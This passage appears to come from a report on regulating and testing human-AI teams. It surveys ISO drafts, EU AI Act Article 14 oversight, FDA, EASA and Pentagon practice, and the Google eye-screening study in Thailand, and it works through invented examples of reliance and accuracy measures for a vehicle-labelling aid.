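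The second project, ISO/IEC 25880, would go further by setting requirements as well as giving guidance on human-machine teaming. ISO lists it at stage 20, with a first draft from the working group. It covers "organizational implementation", meaning how an organisation puts teaming into practice when it operates an AI system. That could include who may overrule the system and how staff learn to work with it. An organisation could do all this well and still not know whether its human-machine teams perform better than people working alone, unless the final text also requires it to measure the result.

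### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applications or banks use to assess credit. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

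These duties mostly concern what overseers are able to do, which can differ from what they actually do. Suppose a recruiter uses software that rejects 200 applicants, 20 of them wrongly. The recruiter has read the instructions and a warning about automation bias, can see the reason for each rejection, and can reverse any of them with one click. On a busy afternoon, the recruiter reverses two of the 20. Every feature on the list is present, but 90% of the wrongful rejections stand. Because the article uses the word "effective", a regulator could argue that this oversight falls short, but the article gives no figure to support that argument.

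Other articles fill part of the gap. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance to suit the system's purpose. A provider could set a threshold for the share of errors that overseers catch, but the Act does not expressly require this or a trial with overseers. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the example, the employer would have to choose a suitable recruiter but not check how many mistakes the recruiter caught.

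Article 14 contains one numerical rule. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement and border control where the law treats it as disproportionate. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. But if the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 20%. Reviewers who work separately can still make the same mistake when two faces look alike.

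The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Under the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in recruitment or credit. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

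A main reason for the delay was that the supporting standards were not ready. The European Commission had asked CEN and its sister body CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. Such standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to show in another way that its system meets those requirements.

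The draft standard meant for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3, Part 3 of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is to contain both requirements and guidance on human oversight, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Because it applies across sectors, including to recruitment software and exam marking, it can hardly set one acceptable error rate for overseers. It could, however, require providers to choose a rate and measure it with real people, which would give regulators a way to check compliance with Article 14's general duty.

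The legal presumption depends on a standard being listed in the Official Journal, and publication as a European standard is not enough. The 2023 quality standard, for example, has been available in Europe since August 2024 as CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 25059* (2024). Even without a listing, a standard of this kind gives providers useful terms and structure.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much more experience with testing devices with users. Its quality regulation requires manufacturers to confirm that a device meets the needs of its intended use. FDA guidance from 2016 explains how to test devices with users. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can use another approach that satisfies the law, but many follow it because FDA reviewers know what to expect from it.

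The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm. Entering the dose on an infusion pump is one, because a nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0 could kill a patient. People from each group of intended users then carry out these tasks under realistic conditions, with an interface that represents the final design. Their training should resemble what real users will get. Testers record errors, near misses and difficulties, and ask the participants afterwards what went wrong.

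The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. A pump for both hospitals and homes might need 15 nurses and 15 patients. Groups of this size are enough to reveal most common problems but not rare ones. If one nurse in ten would misread a screen, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will do so. If only one in 50 would misread it, the chance falls to 26%. The FDA does not set an acceptable error rate. Manufacturers must instead investigate the cause of each serious error and show that they have reduced the remaining risk as far as they reasonably can.

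A test of this kind shows whether people can operate a device safely. With AI, people may operate a device perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. A radiologist might understand every mark that the software puts on a scan and still accept one that is wrong. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts addressed this in one of their ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, which is to focus on the performance of the human-AI team and not just the model alone. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers for evidence of how well the device performs and whether users can understand the information it gives them. The FDA can also approve some planned changes to a model in advance.

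The FDA has gone beyond guidance for some products. A binding rule from 2020 covers software that draws clinicians' attention to suspicious areas on certain medical images, including mammograms. Manufacturers must provide test results showing that the software improves the performance of the people who read the images. They usually show this with a reader study, in which doctors read the same cases with and without the software, but the rule also allows other suitable tests.

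Unlike the Pentagon's manual and Article 14, this rule specifies the outcome that matters, which is how well the doctor reads the image, and implies a baseline, the doctor without the software. It does not specify how large the improvement must be. Suppose radiologists find 80 of 100 cancers without the software and 84 with it, but their false alarms among 1,000 healthy patients rise from 100 to 150. The rule requires manufacturers to use appropriate measures of accuracy, and reviewers must judge whether finding four more cancers is worth 50 more false alarms.

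The rule can be this precise because the task is narrow. Every case has a correct answer, which doctors can often establish later with a biopsy, and radiologists were already doing the same job without the software. With a general-purpose chatbot, not every request has a correct answer, and there is no group of people who were already doing the same job.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators also look at equipment and crew together. Since 2007, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has included a section on equipment that the flight crew uses in its certification specifications for large aeroplanes. A manufacturer must show that trained crew members can safely perform all the tasks the equipment is intended for. The design must also help the crew manage errors that people can reasonably be expected to make. Manufacturers can gather the evidence in mock-ups, simulators and test flights.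 The specifications become conditions of approval when EASA applies them to a particular aircraft, though they are not laws in themselves.

EASA's March 2024 concept paper, which gives guidance on machine learning, divides AI into levels by the relationship between person and machine. At level 1, the AI assists a person. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, which EASA divides into cooperation and collaboration. Level 3 is advanced automation, which the 2024 guidance does not cover.

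The difference between cooperation and collaboration affects how testers should design a trial. In cooperation, the division of tasks is fixed beforehand. If an engine fault forces a crew to divert, the pilot might ask for suitable airports, and the AI ranks them. In collaboration, the pilot and the AI work on the problem together and can redistribute tasks as they go. The AI might warn that fog is forming at the pilot's chosen airport, the pilot might explain that the alternative has a shorter runway, and the AI might then take over the fuel calculations while the pilot flies.

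Testers can check the first arrangement with a script that fixes who does what. For the second, they also need scenarios in which responsibilities change at awkward moments, and they must check whether the pilot still knows who is doing each task. In its guidance, EASA therefore expects collaborative systems to support shared situation awareness, a common understanding between the person and the system of what is going on. The National Academies committee had named this kind of shifting workload among the characteristics for which it found no clear standards. Manufacturers can use EASA's categories to determine when the problem arises and which abilities the design should have, but the categories don't include a pass mark for the team's performance.

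In November 2025 EASA began to turn this work into formal specifications by proposing a text on AI trustworthiness for levels 1 and 2. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA designed it to be consistent with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA plans a further proposal to apply it to particular areas of aviation. Until EASA adopts the specifications, manufacturers have to combine the existing rules on crew equipment with guidance and case-by-case agreements with the agency.

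The table compares the main instruments. "Threshold" means a stated level of performance that people using the system must reach.

| Instrument | Force | User testing required | Threshold given |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST outline for a TEVV standard (2025) | Outline of a voluntary standard | No; suggests methods from social science | None |
| NIST AI 200-2 (2026 draft) | Voluntary | Only if the organisation's aims call for it | None |
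| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) | Voluntary | Depends on the risks that testers identify | Left to the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023, under revision) | Voluntary | No; names qualities such as user controllability | None |
| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | Voluntary guidance | No fixed requirement | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not expressly | None; two reviewers for remote biometric matches |
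| FDA human-factors guidance (2016) | Not binding, but widely followed | Yes, at least 15 people per user group | No fixed error rate |
| FDA rule on image-reading software (2020) | Binding | Usually, through a reader study | Better than readers without the software |
| EASA specifications on crew equipment (2007) | Condition of aircraft approval | Evidence about trained crews, often from simulators | Safe performance of all intended tasks |
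| EASA proposal on AI trustworthiness (2025) | Proposal | Evidence on human factors | No general figure |

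## Setting requirements for people and AI before the system is built

Neither the military rules nor most of the civil ones set a pass mark for the people who use an AI system, so each buyer or developer has to set its own. The pass mark goes in the requirements, the written statements of what the system must achieve, which testers later check. The National Academies committee wanted attention to users to begin as early as possible, and cost is one reason. Changing a system can cost up to 60 to 100 times as much once its design is final, according to *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), a draft of the national standard ANSI/HFES 400-2021 from the US Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES). That figure comes from work in the 1990s, so it is a poor guide to the cost of retraining a model today, though retraining cannot fix problems such as a slow network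 or an understaffed shift.

A team sets requirements for people and AI in six steps. It observes how people do the job now, analyses their tasks and decisions, and describes how they will use the new system. The team then divides the work between person and AI, lists what users must notice and do when the AI fails, and writes requirements that testers can check.

### Observing the work

Google learned how much observation can reveal when it took an eye-screening AI to Thailand. The tool looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to 10 weeks.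 Google's model identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) covered 11 clinics. Researchers visited regularly over eight months to observe and interview nurses, while a parallel study evaluated the model's performance. The model was trained on high-quality scans and rejected any picture below a set quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. Patients with rejected pictures had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse believed there was no sign of disease.

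Rejecting a fifth of the pictures can affect more than a fifth of the patients. If each patient needs one usable picture of each eye, and the model rejects 20% of pictures at random, 36% of patients will have at least one picture rejected. In practice, both pictures come from the same dim room, so the share of patients affected would probably fall between 20% and 36%.

The internet connection caused further delays. Each picture took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. At that rate, a clinic that took two pictures of each of 60 patients would spend two to three hours on uploading alone. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

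*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a prospective study in Thailand's health-care system, found that a deep-learning system detected sight-threatening disease about as accurately as retina specialists, so the model's accuracy was not the main problem.

*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) blames the failures on a poor understanding of how the clinics already worked. This is only partly fair, because Google was in the clinics to find such problems before releasing the tool widely, and it changed the procedure as a result. Eye specialists began to review rejected photographs together with the patient's records, replacing the automatic referral, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. But the quality threshold was already in place when the nurses started using the tool. If the developers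 had first run 200 ordinary photographs from these clinics through the model, they could have expected it to reject more than 40. They could then have retrained it on dimmer photographs or bought lamps for the clinics.

### Analysing the tasks and dividing the work

A task analysis breaks a job into steps and records what each step needs, how long it takes and what can go wrong. A cognitive task analysis records, for each decision, what people look at and what they have to know. The Thai nurses' main difficulty was deciding who needed an ophthalmologist. Beede and colleagues found that most felt able to recognise the disease but didn't know how to judge its severity, so they relied on a remote specialist. An AI that graded severity would have given the more skilled nurses something they lacked, but one that only separated normal eyes from abnormal ones would have added little for them.

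An invented example illustrates the remaining steps. An army unit wants an AI aid that labels vehicles in aerial images. Its analysts work through 600 images a shift, spend 40 seconds on each and label 80% of them correctly. Observers notice that analysts often settle doubtful cases by checking the previous day's image of the same road, which the AI won't have.

The team next describes what screen and connection analysts will have when they use the aid, who will act on its labels, and how soon. The description should also cover what happens when the AI gives no answer. In Thailand the original plan was to refer the patient, so patients whose photographs were blurred were sent to another clinic.

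The team can then compare ways of dividing the work between the analysts and the AI, which human factors engineers call function allocation. At 40 seconds per image, the analysts now take 6 hours 40 minutes to label all 600 images. If the AI labels every image first and an analyst needs 25 seconds to check each one, this falls to 4 hours 10 minutes. If the AI labels 400 easy images alone, the analysts need only 2 hours 13 minutes for the other 200. But nobody checks those 400, so if 3% of their labels are wrong, 12 errors reach the people who act on them. The unit decides that an analyst will check every image, because a wrong label could lead to an attack on a civilian lorry.

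For each way the AI could fail, the team asks how an analyst would notice, what the analyst could do, and how much time the analyst would have. For example, the AI might mislabel a snow-covered truck with high confidence. An analyst who sees the label first may never examine the truck properly, so the designers might show the picture without the label for a few seconds. If the network drops, old labels might stay on the screen over a new picture, and the analyst would need a visible warning and a way to switch the labels off.

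The Thai nurses could easily tell when the model had rejected a picture, but they had few useful ways to respond. Some lost time retaking or editing photographs. HFES recommends analysing likely errors and misuse early, when designers can still add features that prevent them.

### Writing a requirement that testers can check

A buyer of the invented aid could write this requirement: "Analysts using it shall score at least 5 points above their unaided 80%, and no more than 10 points below their unaided score on images the AI gets wrong." This would be better than "The model shall be 85% accurate," which testers could check without involving any analysts.

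Because the requirement includes the words "analysts using it", testers must run a trial with people. The buyer should specify which people, such as analysts from the unit who have had the normal training and did not help to design the aid. Their score is the share of images they label correctly within the time they have at work. Images that the AI does not label must count too. Otherwise the developer could improve the result by making the aid refuse difficult images, which would put the analysts in the same position as the Thai nurses.

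The analysts' unaided score of 80% is the baseline. Without it, an aid that lowered analysts' scores from 88% to 85% could still pass the test. The baseline must also come from images as difficult as those in the test. If the test images are easier than the unit's usual ones, analysts might score 86% unaided and 87% with the aid, which would meet the 85% requirement even though the aid added only one point. The contract should therefore require testers to measure the unaided score again on images comparable to the test images, and to measure the required 5-point gain from that new score.

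The 5 points are percentage points, so the analysts' accuracy would rise from 80% to 85%. A relative improvement of 5% would raise it only to 84%. On 1,000 images, the 5-point gain means 50 more correct labels, and the buyer has to judge whether that is worth the price of the aid and the training.

The second half of the requirement limits over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. If the model labels 850 of 1,000 images correctly and the analysts accept every label, they score 85% and meet the first half without contributing anything. But they also mislabel all 150 images the AI gets wrong, so they fail the second half. Analysts who ignored the AI would meet the second half but stay at 80% and fail the first.

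The limit is set relative to the analysts' unaided score on those same images because images that confuse an AI may also be hard for people. If analysts working alone label 70% of them correctly, their score with the aid must be at least 60%. This allows up to 15 extra mistakes on the 150 images. If the analysts make all 15, they would need 65 more correct labels on the other 850 images to end up with 50 more overall.

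A limit of zero would be safer but may be unattainable, since a wrong suggestion can sway even a careful analyst. The 10-point limit is a judgement about how much harm the unit will accept in return for the benefit. If mistaking an ambulance for a military truck is much worse than the reverse, the buyer should set a separate limit for that error. The requirement also needs to state the operating conditions it covers, such as altitude, weather and time of day.

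The Thai project could have used a similar requirement, for example that 95% of patients leave with a result the same morning when tested with the clinic's own camera, lighting and connection. I made up the 95% as an illustration, but testing the system against any such figure would have exposed the slow uploads.

### Changing requirements as the team learns

Engineers may object that nobody knows at this stage what the AI will be able to do, and that early requirements will fix the design while they are still learning about it. GAO's report on weapons testing gives this objection some support, criticising the Pentagon's linear approach, in which testing starts once enough of the requirements and design are set. Under the Pentagon's proposed testing continuum, which is not yet policy, requirements would also move from separate performance figures towards "system behaviours".

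Requiring a model to be "85% accurate" fixes a property of one component, while a requirement about analysts' scores leaves developers free to change the model, the screen or the training. HFES notes that prototypes and other stand-ins can replace working software in early user tests, so the team can check whether its targets are realistic before any model exists. For example, it could show analysts 200 images with labels prepared by a colleague, with 30 of the labels deliberately wrong. If the analysts barely improve with labels that are 85% correct, the buyer knows it needs a better model or a better way of presenting the labels.

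Even so, a requirement about analysts' scores can discourage changes to how they do the job. The developers might discover that the AI is most useful for picking out the 50 images in a shift that deserve a second look, which the required score would not measure. The unit should then rewrite the requirement, but only before the acceptance trial and with its reasons recorded, so that a developer who misses a target can't simply ask for an easier one.

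The Pentagon's rules for software programmes already include a way to manage such changes. Each programme must have a "user agreement", which commits users to continuous involvement and sets out who decides on required capabilities and user acceptance.

### Human readiness levels

Managers also need to know whether the work on users is keeping pace with the engineering. Government agencies and companies commonly use technology readiness levels to rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. ANSI/HFES 400-2021 adds nine corresponding human readiness levels, which rate how ready the technology is for its intended users, not how ready the users are. According to *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, by Salazar, See and colleagues, a working group of nearly 30 people from government, industry and universities started refining the scale in 2019.

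| Level | Human readiness | Technology readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles of human performance and behaviour | Basic scientific principles |
| 2 | Concepts and guidelines for human use | Idea for a technology or application |
| 3 | Requirements for supporting users | Proof of concept for critical functions |
| 4 | Modelling, tests of parts of the task, comparison of design options | Components working in a laboratory |
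| 5 | User trials of prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission | Components working in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Mature design for users, shown in a realistic simulation or the real setting | Prototype working in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Full test of that design with representative users in the operational environment | Prototype working in the operational environment |
| 8 | Test and approval of the completed system with representative users in mission operations | Completed system qualified through tests |
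| 9 | Successful use across all intended conditions, with monitoring of people and system | System proven in missions |

Teams do most of the analysis that leads to requirements at levels 2 and 3, and revise it at level 4. Up to that point, colleagues or students can stand in for users. From level 5, the people in the trials must be independent of the design team and more like the real users.

A human readiness level below the technology level is a warning that engineers are fixing the design before anyone knows whether people can use it. In its draft, HFES rates a gap of one level as a moderate risk early in development and a high risk by technology level 7, when the engineering design is essentially frozen. It rates a gap of three levels or more as a very high risk at any stage. For example, if the vehicle aid had worked on live drone pictures but only its developers had tried the screen,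 it would be at technology level 7 and at most human readiness level 4. Early on, the work on users can safely be a level or two ahead of the technology, as in the trial with prepared labels, but human readiness cannot reach level 7 without operational hardware and software.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes an Army system that was not ready for its users. The Army found that the task analyses were incomplete, important functions were hard to use, and no requirement covered whether a soldier could carry the equipment. Level 3 calls for complete task analyses and for requirements like the missing one.

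A human readiness level is a single number, so it is easy to report, but its reliability depends on the evidence behind it. Handley (2025) points out in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that the standard does not specify a process for producing that evidence, so one team might claim level 6 after a trial with 40 analysts and another after a trial with four.

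With AI, a rating can also go out of date when developers retrain the model. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, recommend reassessing the system after every significant update, but they acknowledge that deciding which updates are significant is subjective. They also write that robust evidence of the scale's effect on error rates or costs is still lacking, although Handley served on the committee that drafted the standard.

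The Pentagon has adopted the standard anyway. Censer reports in Aerospace America that Judi See, who led the writing committee, expects the scale to appear in contracts, which would lead many companies to start using it.

### How early the Pentagon involves testers and users

Human readiness levels can show that a programme has neglected its users, but other policies determine when testers and users get involved. GAO's December 2025 report, GAO-26-107009, compared these Pentagon policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and getting feedback from users throughout. The policies reflected these practices mainly for software and urgent purchases, and largely omitted them for the two types of programme that account for most spending on weapons.

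GAO also looked at eight programmes, and officials from nearly half said they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the system. This can cause trouble later because the strategy influences what data the contractor must hand over. Air Force testers told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Navy testers said programme managers had little incentive to approach them early, and that many put off testing while they dealt with other problems. The test plans for the Air Force and Navy programmes did not explain how testing would incorporate continuing feedback from users.

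GAO based these findings on documents and interviews. It did not measure whether programmes that involved testers early produced better systems, and its report is only indirect evidence about AI. Still, involving testers late could especially harm an AI programme if they discover after the contract is signed that they have no right to the training data or earlier versions of the model.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, including all those addressed to the Army and the Air Force, and partly agreed with five. It also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO clarified that the delays had several causes, including technical problems that programmes discovered late.

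The Navy rejected one recommendation, to require user agreements in its test strategies and plans. It said its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators and others to identify mission tasks and measures. GAO replied that this is not the same as a process for getting users' input throughout testing. GAO has the better argument, because a sailor who helps choose the measures at the start may never see a prototype.

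All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, according to GAO. The Navy planned to change its test manual to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives onto their test teams, but gave no date.

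## Measuring how well people and AI perform together

The requirement for the vehicle-labelling aid compares analysts who use it with analysts working alone, but testers can also use other baselines.

### Three baselines

The National Academies committee named three baselines for a human-AI system: the person alone, the AI alone, and the system's previous version. It described outperforming them as a fundamental measure of success, but its wording does not make clear whether a system must beat all three or only one.

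The difference matters most when the AI is more accurate than its users. Analysts who score 80% alone can reach 85% just by accepting every label from an AI that is 85% accurate. Scoring above 85% is a stronger result because it requires the analysts to correct more of the AI's mistakes than they introduce.

Researchers call this stronger result synergy or complementarity, but they don't all define it the same way. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, require the team to beat both the person and the AI. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, require the team only to beat the AI working alone. If people alone score 80%, the AI alone 70% and the two together 75%, the team has complementarity by Schoeffer and colleagues' definition, even though the people scored higher without the AI.

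*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports that human-AI teams fail to beat their better member in 70% of studies, and attributes this to overlapping errors. For example, if analysts alone get 80 of 400 images wrong, and those 80 include all 60 that the AI gets wrong, then choosing between the analyst's answer and the AI's label cannot score higher than the AI alone.

The right baseline depends on what the buyer could do instead. The invented army unit has already ruled out using unchecked labels, so it is choosing between analysts with the aid and analysts without it. It should still measure the AI alone, because this takes little extra work and shows whether the analysts' checks improve accuracy. A unit that already has an older aid should compare the new one with that. If analysts score 83% with the old aid and 86% with the new one, the purchase gains three points,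 not the six it would gain over analysts with no aid.

The name of a baseline can be misleading. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), the "human-only" participants already had the output of a conventional planning algorithm, so they were more like people using an earlier system than people working alone. Participants who also had a language model's help scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the human-only and AI-only baselines. Some participants may still have done worse with the extra help, because the average doesn't show individual results.

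### The vehicle-labelling aid on 400 images

Suppose the unit tests its aid on 400 images, each showing one military or civilian vehicle. The results below are invented.

| Correct labels | Where the AI is right (340 images) | Where the AI is wrong (60 images) | All 400 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 280 (82%) | 40 (67%) | 320 (80%) |
| AI alone | 340 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 340 (85%) |
| Analysts with the aid | 323 (95%) | 21 (35%) | 344 (86%) |

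The analysts improve by 6 points overall, which meets the requirement of at least 5. But the requirement also limits the drop in their score on images the AI gets wrong to 10 points. They labelled 67% of those images correctly on their own, so they need to label at least 57%, or 34 images, correctly with the aid. They label only 21 correctly, so the aid does not meet the requirement.

The overall score hides this problem because the AI is right far more often than it is wrong. The analysts get 43 more images right where the AI is right and 19 fewer where it is wrong, for a net gain of 24.

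The analysts label only four more images correctly than the AI does alone, because they correct 21 of its errors but reject 17 of its correct labels. A coin tossed 38 times would split at least that unevenly more often than not, so the trial is weak evidence that the analysts add any accuracy. They might still be valuable if most of the errors they correct are civilian vehicles labelled as military, and most of the errors they introduce are military vehicles labelled as civilian. In that case, they could prevent attacks on civilians, though they would miss some military trucks. The unit has to count the two kinds of error separately to find out.

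### When the AI becomes less accurate

The 86% applies to an AI that is right on 85% of images. Testers can estimate the effect of a less accurate AI by assuming that the analysts' four percentages in the table stay the same. The aid raises their score by 12.6 points where the AI is right and lowers it by 31.7 points where it is wrong, so each wrong label cancels the benefit of about 2.5 right ones. If the AI's accuracy is below about 71%, the analysts would therefore do better without the aid. With an AI that is 60% accurate, for example, they would score 71% with the aid and 76% without.

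The analysts reject 5% of the AI's right labels and correct 35% of its wrong ones. Once the AI is more than 87.5% accurate, they reject more right labels than they correct wrong ones, so their checks lower accuracy on average. The team beats both the analysts alone and the AI alone only when the AI's accuracy is between 71% and 87.5%.

The percentages will not stay fixed if analysts notice the decline and change their behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to rely too much on highly accurate systems and too little on poor ones. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls to 65%, and the analysts, now wary, score 88% where it is right and 60% where it is wrong. They would score 78% overall, slightly better than the 77% they would score alone. But analysts who never learn what the vehicles really were may not notice that the AI has got worse.

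The assumption also fails if the images change. Haze that lowers the AI's accuracy may also make the images harder for people to read, which would lower the analysts' unaided score. Or the AI's mistakes may become so obvious that analysts catch far more than 35% of them. The unit should therefore treat 71% as a warning, and measure the analysts' scores again well before the AI's accuracy falls that far.

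Testers can use the same arithmetic when a trial contains more AI errors than normal use would. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a model that was 86% accurate. They chose the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, which gave them plenty of errors to study. If the vehicle trial had the same mix, the analysts would score 65% with the aid and 75% without it, and the aid would look harmful. To recover the 86% and 80%, the testers would have to weight the results to match normal use, where the AI is right 85% of the time and wrong 15%. Even then, analysts who see so many errors may become more suspicious of the aid than they would be at work.

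### Over-reliance and under-reliance

When an analyst and the AI both mislabel a civilian lorry as military, the analyst may have followed the AI or made the same mistake independently. Testers can find out by asking the analyst for one answer before the AI's label appears and another afterwards. If they do this for the 400 images, the analysts' first answers might score the same as their answers did without the AI.

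| First answer | AI's label | Final answer | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 275 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 19 |

On 60 images, the analysts were wrong at first and the AI was right. They adopted its label in 48 cases and kept their own wrong answer in 12, so their under-reliance rate was 20%. On 40 images, they were right at first and the AI was wrong. They kept their answer in 20 cases and gave it up in 20, so their over-reliance rate was 50%. Schemmer and colleagues instead report how often people make the right choice, calling the 48 out of 60 "relative AI reliance" (80%) and the 20 out of 40 "relative self-reliance" (50%).

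These rates leave out the 300 images on which the analyst's first answer and the AI's label agreed. When an analyst keeps an answer that the AI's label matches, nobody can tell which of the two the analyst relied on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases for the same reason.

Other researchers use a broader definition, which counts every wrong final answer. Under this definition, over-reliance in the same trial rises to 65%, because the analysts gave a wrong final answer on 39 of the 60 images the AI got wrong. Under-reliance falls to 5%, because they gave a wrong final answer on 17 of the 340 images the AI got right.

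Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, of which ten used the broad definition and ten the narrow one. The other two used a scheme in which switching from a wrong answer to correct advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance", although most people would call it sensible. A contract that limits over-reliance should therefore state which cases to count and what to divide them by. The narrow rates are better for finding out whether the aid leads analysts to abandon correct answers. The broad rates are closer to what matters to the people who act on the labels, who receive 39 wrong labels whatever the analysts first thought.

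Simpler measures can be misleading. The analysts' final answer agrees with the AI on 362 images, or 90.5%, but this figure includes agreement with the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones. The "switch fraction" in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) is the share of initial disagreements in which people change to the AI's answer, which here is 68 out of 100. Another group of analysts could also switch 68 times by adopting correct advice in only 28 cases and giving up all 40 of their own right answers. They would finish with 28 right answers on those 100 images, compared with 68 for the analysts in the table.

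Reporting both kinds of reliance also helps to explain a disappointing overall score. In one data set that Campagner and colleagues analysed, radiologists reading knee scans kept 202 of 223 right answers when the AI's advice was wrong, but adopted the AI's right advice in only 46 of the 284 cases where their own first answer was wrong. Campagner and colleagues attribute failures like this one to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts suggest a different explanation, because these radiologists readily corrected the AI and lost most of the possible benefit by keeping their own wrong answers.

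An intervention can raise a combined score without helping people spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Testers can also estimate how much room for improvement remains. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people's results with the best results possible from their own predictions and the AI's. In the vehicle trial, the AI is right in 60 of the 100 initial disagreements. Someone who knew only that would always side with the AI and get 340 right answers. Suppose the analysts also say how sure they are, and they are certain in 30 of the disagreements and right in 24 of those. Siding with them in those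 30 and with the AI in the rest would give 358 right answers. The analysts get 344, so better training or a better screen might gain up to 14 more.

Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may become attached to their first answer, and that in many real jobs nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the AI's advice. Asking for a first answer might therefore make analysts over-rely on the AI less in the trial than at work. If testers show the label from the start, they can't calculate the narrow rates, but they can still check whether analysts distinguish good labels from bad. The analysts overrule the AI 38 times. If they picked those images at random, they would correct about 6 errors and change about 32 right labels to wrong ones. They correct 21 errors and change 17 right labels to wrong ones, which is much better than chance.

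Most of these measures also assume that each case has a known right answer and that the user either accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that this often isn't true of generative AI. A chatbot's summary of a maintenance document can be partly right, and the officer who reads it has usually not written their own summary first. Testers could give the officer a summary of 20 statements, three of them wrong, and count how many errors the officer corrects and how many right statements the officer wrongly changes. These counts would give the broad rates but not the narrow ones.

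### Time

The vehicle analysts take 40 seconds per image without the aid and 25 seconds with it. In an hour, they label 90 images without the aid and get 18 wrong, or label 144 with it and get about 20 wrong. The people who act on the labels would therefore receive slightly more errors per hour, even though the analysts have become more accurate. If the unit instead keeps to 600 images a shift, errors fall from 120 to 84. Testers therefore need to know what the unit will do with the time it saves.

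Time also affects the comparison with the AI alone. The analysts take 2 hours 47 minutes to check 400 images and get four more labels right than the AI would alone. That is about 42 minutes of work for each extra correct label, which the unit may find worthwhile only if the analysts prevent the most dangerous errors.

An average can hide long delays. Analysts who average 25 seconds per image might spend 15 seconds on nine images out of ten and nearly two minutes on the tenth, which would be a problem if the difficult images were also the urgent ones. Testers should report the spread of times, with separate results for images the AI labels correctly and incorrectly. If analysts spend no longer on the incorrect labels, they may not be noticing anything unusual about them. When an AI controls something continuously, testers can also measure how long the operator takes to recover after the AI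 fails. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists this "out-of-the-loop recovery time" among the ways to measure performance in unexpected conditions.

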